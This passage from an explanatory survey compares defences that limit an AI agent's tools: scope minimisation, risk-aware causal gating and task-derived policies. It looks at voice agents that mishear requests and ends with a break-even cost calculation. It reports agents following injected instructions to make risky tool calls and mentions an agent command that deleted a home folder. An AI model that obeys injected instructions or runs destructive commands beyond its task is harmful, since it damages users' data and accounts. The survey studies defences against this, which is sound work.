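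*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that online services already define. When someone connects an app to an email or calendar account, the service usually grants the app "scopes", such as permission to read a calendar or to edit one. Some scopes include others. For example, an app that can edit a calendar can normally read it too. MiniScope arranges the scopes in a hierarchy and chooses the smallest set that covers the tools a task needs. An agent asked to read out tomorrow's appointments would receive only the reading scope, so it could not delete any of them.

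The benefit is a firm limit on what the agent can do in the account, however the model behaves. That limit can't be finer than the service's own scopes, so if one scope covers both reading and deleting, the agent gets both. The "smallest" set of permissions can also be ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope assigns weights to permissions and finds the combination with the lowest total, but that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one such combination. If one scope can read every calendar and another can edit a single calendar, neither includes the other, so the choice depends on the weights somebody assigned. MiniScope's limit on permissions and Progent's attack rates are different kinds of results, so they can't be used to rank the two systems.

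**Risk-aware causal gating**, described in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), hides risky tools from the model until the task requires them and the model has permission to use them. Each tool has a description of what must be true before it can run, what it achieves and how risky it is. The system finds a route from the current situation to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tools on that route. For example, `send_email` stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded that the recipient is confirmed.

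If several routes would reach the goal, the system picks the one with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{number of steps} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}.$$

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer sets $\lambda$, the weight on risk. A shortcut that uses one high-risk tool in a single step scores $1 + 4\lambda$, and a safe route of six steps scores 6. The system therefore chooses the safe route whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.25.

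Iyer and Babu tested limits on an agent's tools in 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools, including 80 tasks designed to make a risky tool tempting. When the agent could see all the tools, it made the risky call in response to every injected instruction. When it could see only the tools useful for its next step, with no check on risk, it did so for 25% of the instructions. With risk gating at $\lambda = 2$, it never made the risky call and still completed every task. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the attacks still failed, but the system blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool, and overall success fell to 89%.

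Seven commercial and open models all had an attack rate of 25% without gating and zero with it. The design explains this uniformity, since no model can call a tool that the program withholds. The perfect task success is weaker evidence because the tasks were synthetic, the tools returned prepared answers, and even the agent with all 100 tools completed every task. Real services would be harder to describe accurately, and the program could offer a tool too early if its risk label were wrong.

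### When the request itself is wrong

All three systems confine an agent that starts with the correct request and later departs from it. Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker may control the emails and web pages the agent reads, but that the user's own request is always harmless. In a voice agent, the transcript of the user's request may be wrong before the agent reads anything else.

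*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a typed request, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is another site for sharing code). A good policy would let the agent open issue 745, write in its comment box and do nothing else. If the request were spoken and a speech recogniser transcribed the number as "754", a policy that fit the transcript equally well would let the agent comment on issue 754 and block it from commenting on issue 745.

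In the formula for expected harm, $A$ stood for the actions that the program will run. When the program derives permissions from the transcript $t$, that set becomes $A(t)$:

$$E[H \mid u] = \sum_t P(t \mid u) \sum_{a \in A(t)} P(a \mid t)\, H(a).$$

For any one transcript, $A(t)$ may be very small. But a different transcript opens a different set, so the worst possible harm depends on every set that some mishearing could open:

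$$\max_{a \,\in\, \bigcup_t A(t)} H(a).$$

If the underlying agent has a shell, and the policy writer will permit whatever the user seems to have asked for in the transcript, then the commands it could permit across all possible transcripts may include nearly everything the shell can do. A fixed set of narrow tools does not depend on the transcript.

The table compares the two approaches on four errors. Its entries follow from how the systems work, not from tests with speech.

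| What goes wrong | Policy derived from the transcript | Fixed narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| An email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox | Blocks it | Block it if no tool forwards mail |
| The model adds the home folder to a command that should delete three project folders | Blocks it, if the policy names the three folders | Block it if the tool can delete only inside the project |
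| "Temp folder" becomes "team folder" | Permits the deletion | Block it if the only tool is `clear_temp()` |
| "Text Anna" becomes "Text Hannah" | Permits the message | Permit it if both are contacts |

The second row matters because it resembles the Claude Code accident of December 2025. A task-derived policy could have prevented that loss, and it could prevent a similar one when a voice agent hears the request correctly but writes a bad command. It also limits the damage from a mishearing, because an agent with permission to clear the team folder still can't clear the rest of the disk or upload the folder to a stranger.

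Progent partly fixes the problem in the third row. A developer can write fixed rules that apply to every task and that the model can't override, such as one that forbids deleting anything in the team folder. Such a rule works like a fixed tool restriction. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used fixed rules only to permit harmless reading tools, but these rules can also forbid actions.

Corrections may be awkward under a strict policy. If the speaker says "no, Anna, not Hannah", the new policy has to permit a message to Anna, which the old one didn't allow. By Progent's definition this widens the permissions, so it needs approval even though the speaker is trying to fix a mistake. An on-screen prompt that names Anna would be a useful check, provided the message to Hannah hasn't already been sent.

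Causal gating depends even more directly on what the microphone picks up. Iyer and Babu warn that the defence fails if untrusted material can set the fact that unlocks a tool. For a voice agent, untrusted material includes a spoken "yes". The Amazon Echo of 2018 could have recorded its recipient as confirmed after it heard "right", which would have opened the gate. A button press would be a much better source for that fact. Even then, gating doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is unlocked, so an agent could still send the wrong message to the right person.

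Evidence from outside the conversation can help an agent interpret a request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe SkillFence, which corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by consulting the user's browsing history and installed apps. If a request could refer to either of two similarly named services and the user has an account with only one, they probably meant that one. A file system could provide a similar clue, since few people ask to clear a folder that a colleague edited a minute ago. Such evidence can only make an interpretation more or less likely, and using it requires giving the agent access to more private data.

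Policies can also be too strict. A short spoken request leaves out much of what the agent will need, so a policy built from it may block a necessary step. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to see what an agent has done with their authority and to intervene while it is still working. This would help a speaker notice a blocked step or a misheard request.

### A break-even calculation

None of these experiments measured how often a misheard request destroys something or what users lose when an agent refuses. An example with invented numbers can at least show which of these quantities matter.

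Suppose a voice agent receives 10,000 requests and mishears 500 of them. With a shell, one of the 500 mistakes destroys files worth $5,000, and the other 499 cost $1 each in time and annoyance. The total is

$$5{,}000 + 499 = \$5{,}499.$$

With fixed tools, all 500 mistakes cost $1 each. But the agent can't serve 1,500 of the requests at all. If each unserved request costs the owner $v$, the total is

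$$500 + 1{,}500\,v.$$

The fixed tools are cheaper when $500 + 1{,}500\,v$ is less than 5,499, that is, when $v$ is below about $3.33. The owner can usually do an unserved job by hand. At $20 an hour, $3.33 covers about ten minutes of work, so the fixed tools are the better choice in this example if typing the request or doing the job at a desk takes less time than that.

The answer moves almost in proportion to the rare loss. For a loss of $L$ dollars, the break-even value is $(L - 1)/1{,}500$:

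| Loss from the one ruinous mistake | Fixed tools are cheaper if an unserved request costs less than |
|---|---|
| $500 | $0.33 |
| $5,000 | $3.33 |
| $50,000 | $33.33 |
| $500,000 | $333.33 |

An owner with good backups might fall in the first row, where even a minor inconvenience is enough to justify the shell. A small business that keeps its only customer records on the same machine might fall in the third.

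The frequency of the ruinous mistake matters just as much as its cost. If a $5,000 loss happens once in 100,000 requests instead of once in 10,000, the break-even value falls to about $0.33, the same as for a $500 loss at the original rate. Ordinary mishearings cost $1 under either design, so doubling them to 1,000 would not change the break-even value unless the ruinous ones doubled too, which would raise it to about $6.67.

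The rate of ruinous mistakes is the hardest number to observe. Suppose they occur at random, once per 10,000 requests on average. An owner who makes 20 requests a day will take about 16 months to reach 10,000, and about 37% of such owners will get through that period without a ruinous mistake. They may reasonably but wrongly conclude from their own experience that the shell is safe.

A developer can also reduce the number of unserved requests by adding narrow tools for common jobs. If a few more tools cut it from 1,500 to 300 without creating serious new risks, the break-even value rises from $3.33 to about $16.66, because the shell's only remaining advantage is serving those 300 requests. The first few tools probably help most, since people tend to repeat the same kinds of request.

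A shell in a sandbox may be cheaper than either original design. Suppose it reduces the ruinous loss from $5,000 to $50 and leaves 500 requests unserved because they need something outside the sandbox. It then costs $549 plus $500v$. This is cheaper than the fixed tools if an unserved request costs more than about 5 cents, and cheaper than the unrestricted shell if one costs less than $9.90. The result depends heavily on the $50 figure, which assumes that the original files stay outside the sandbox and that the agent can't send messages or money from inside it.

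The calculation treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 the same as a certain loss of 50 cents. A company with thousands of similar customers can reasonably do this, but a family that would struggle to find $5,000 should give the rare loss more weight. Some losses, such as losing the only copies of family photographs, have no obvious price.

The value of an unserved request also differs between people. Someone who can walk to a keyboard may lose only a minute to a refusal, while someone with a mobility impairment may have to wait for another person's help. Microsoft had such users partly in mind when it let speech operate the whole Vista desktop. The break-even point is $3.33 for both groups, but many more of the unserved requests from people with mobility impairments will be worth more than that.
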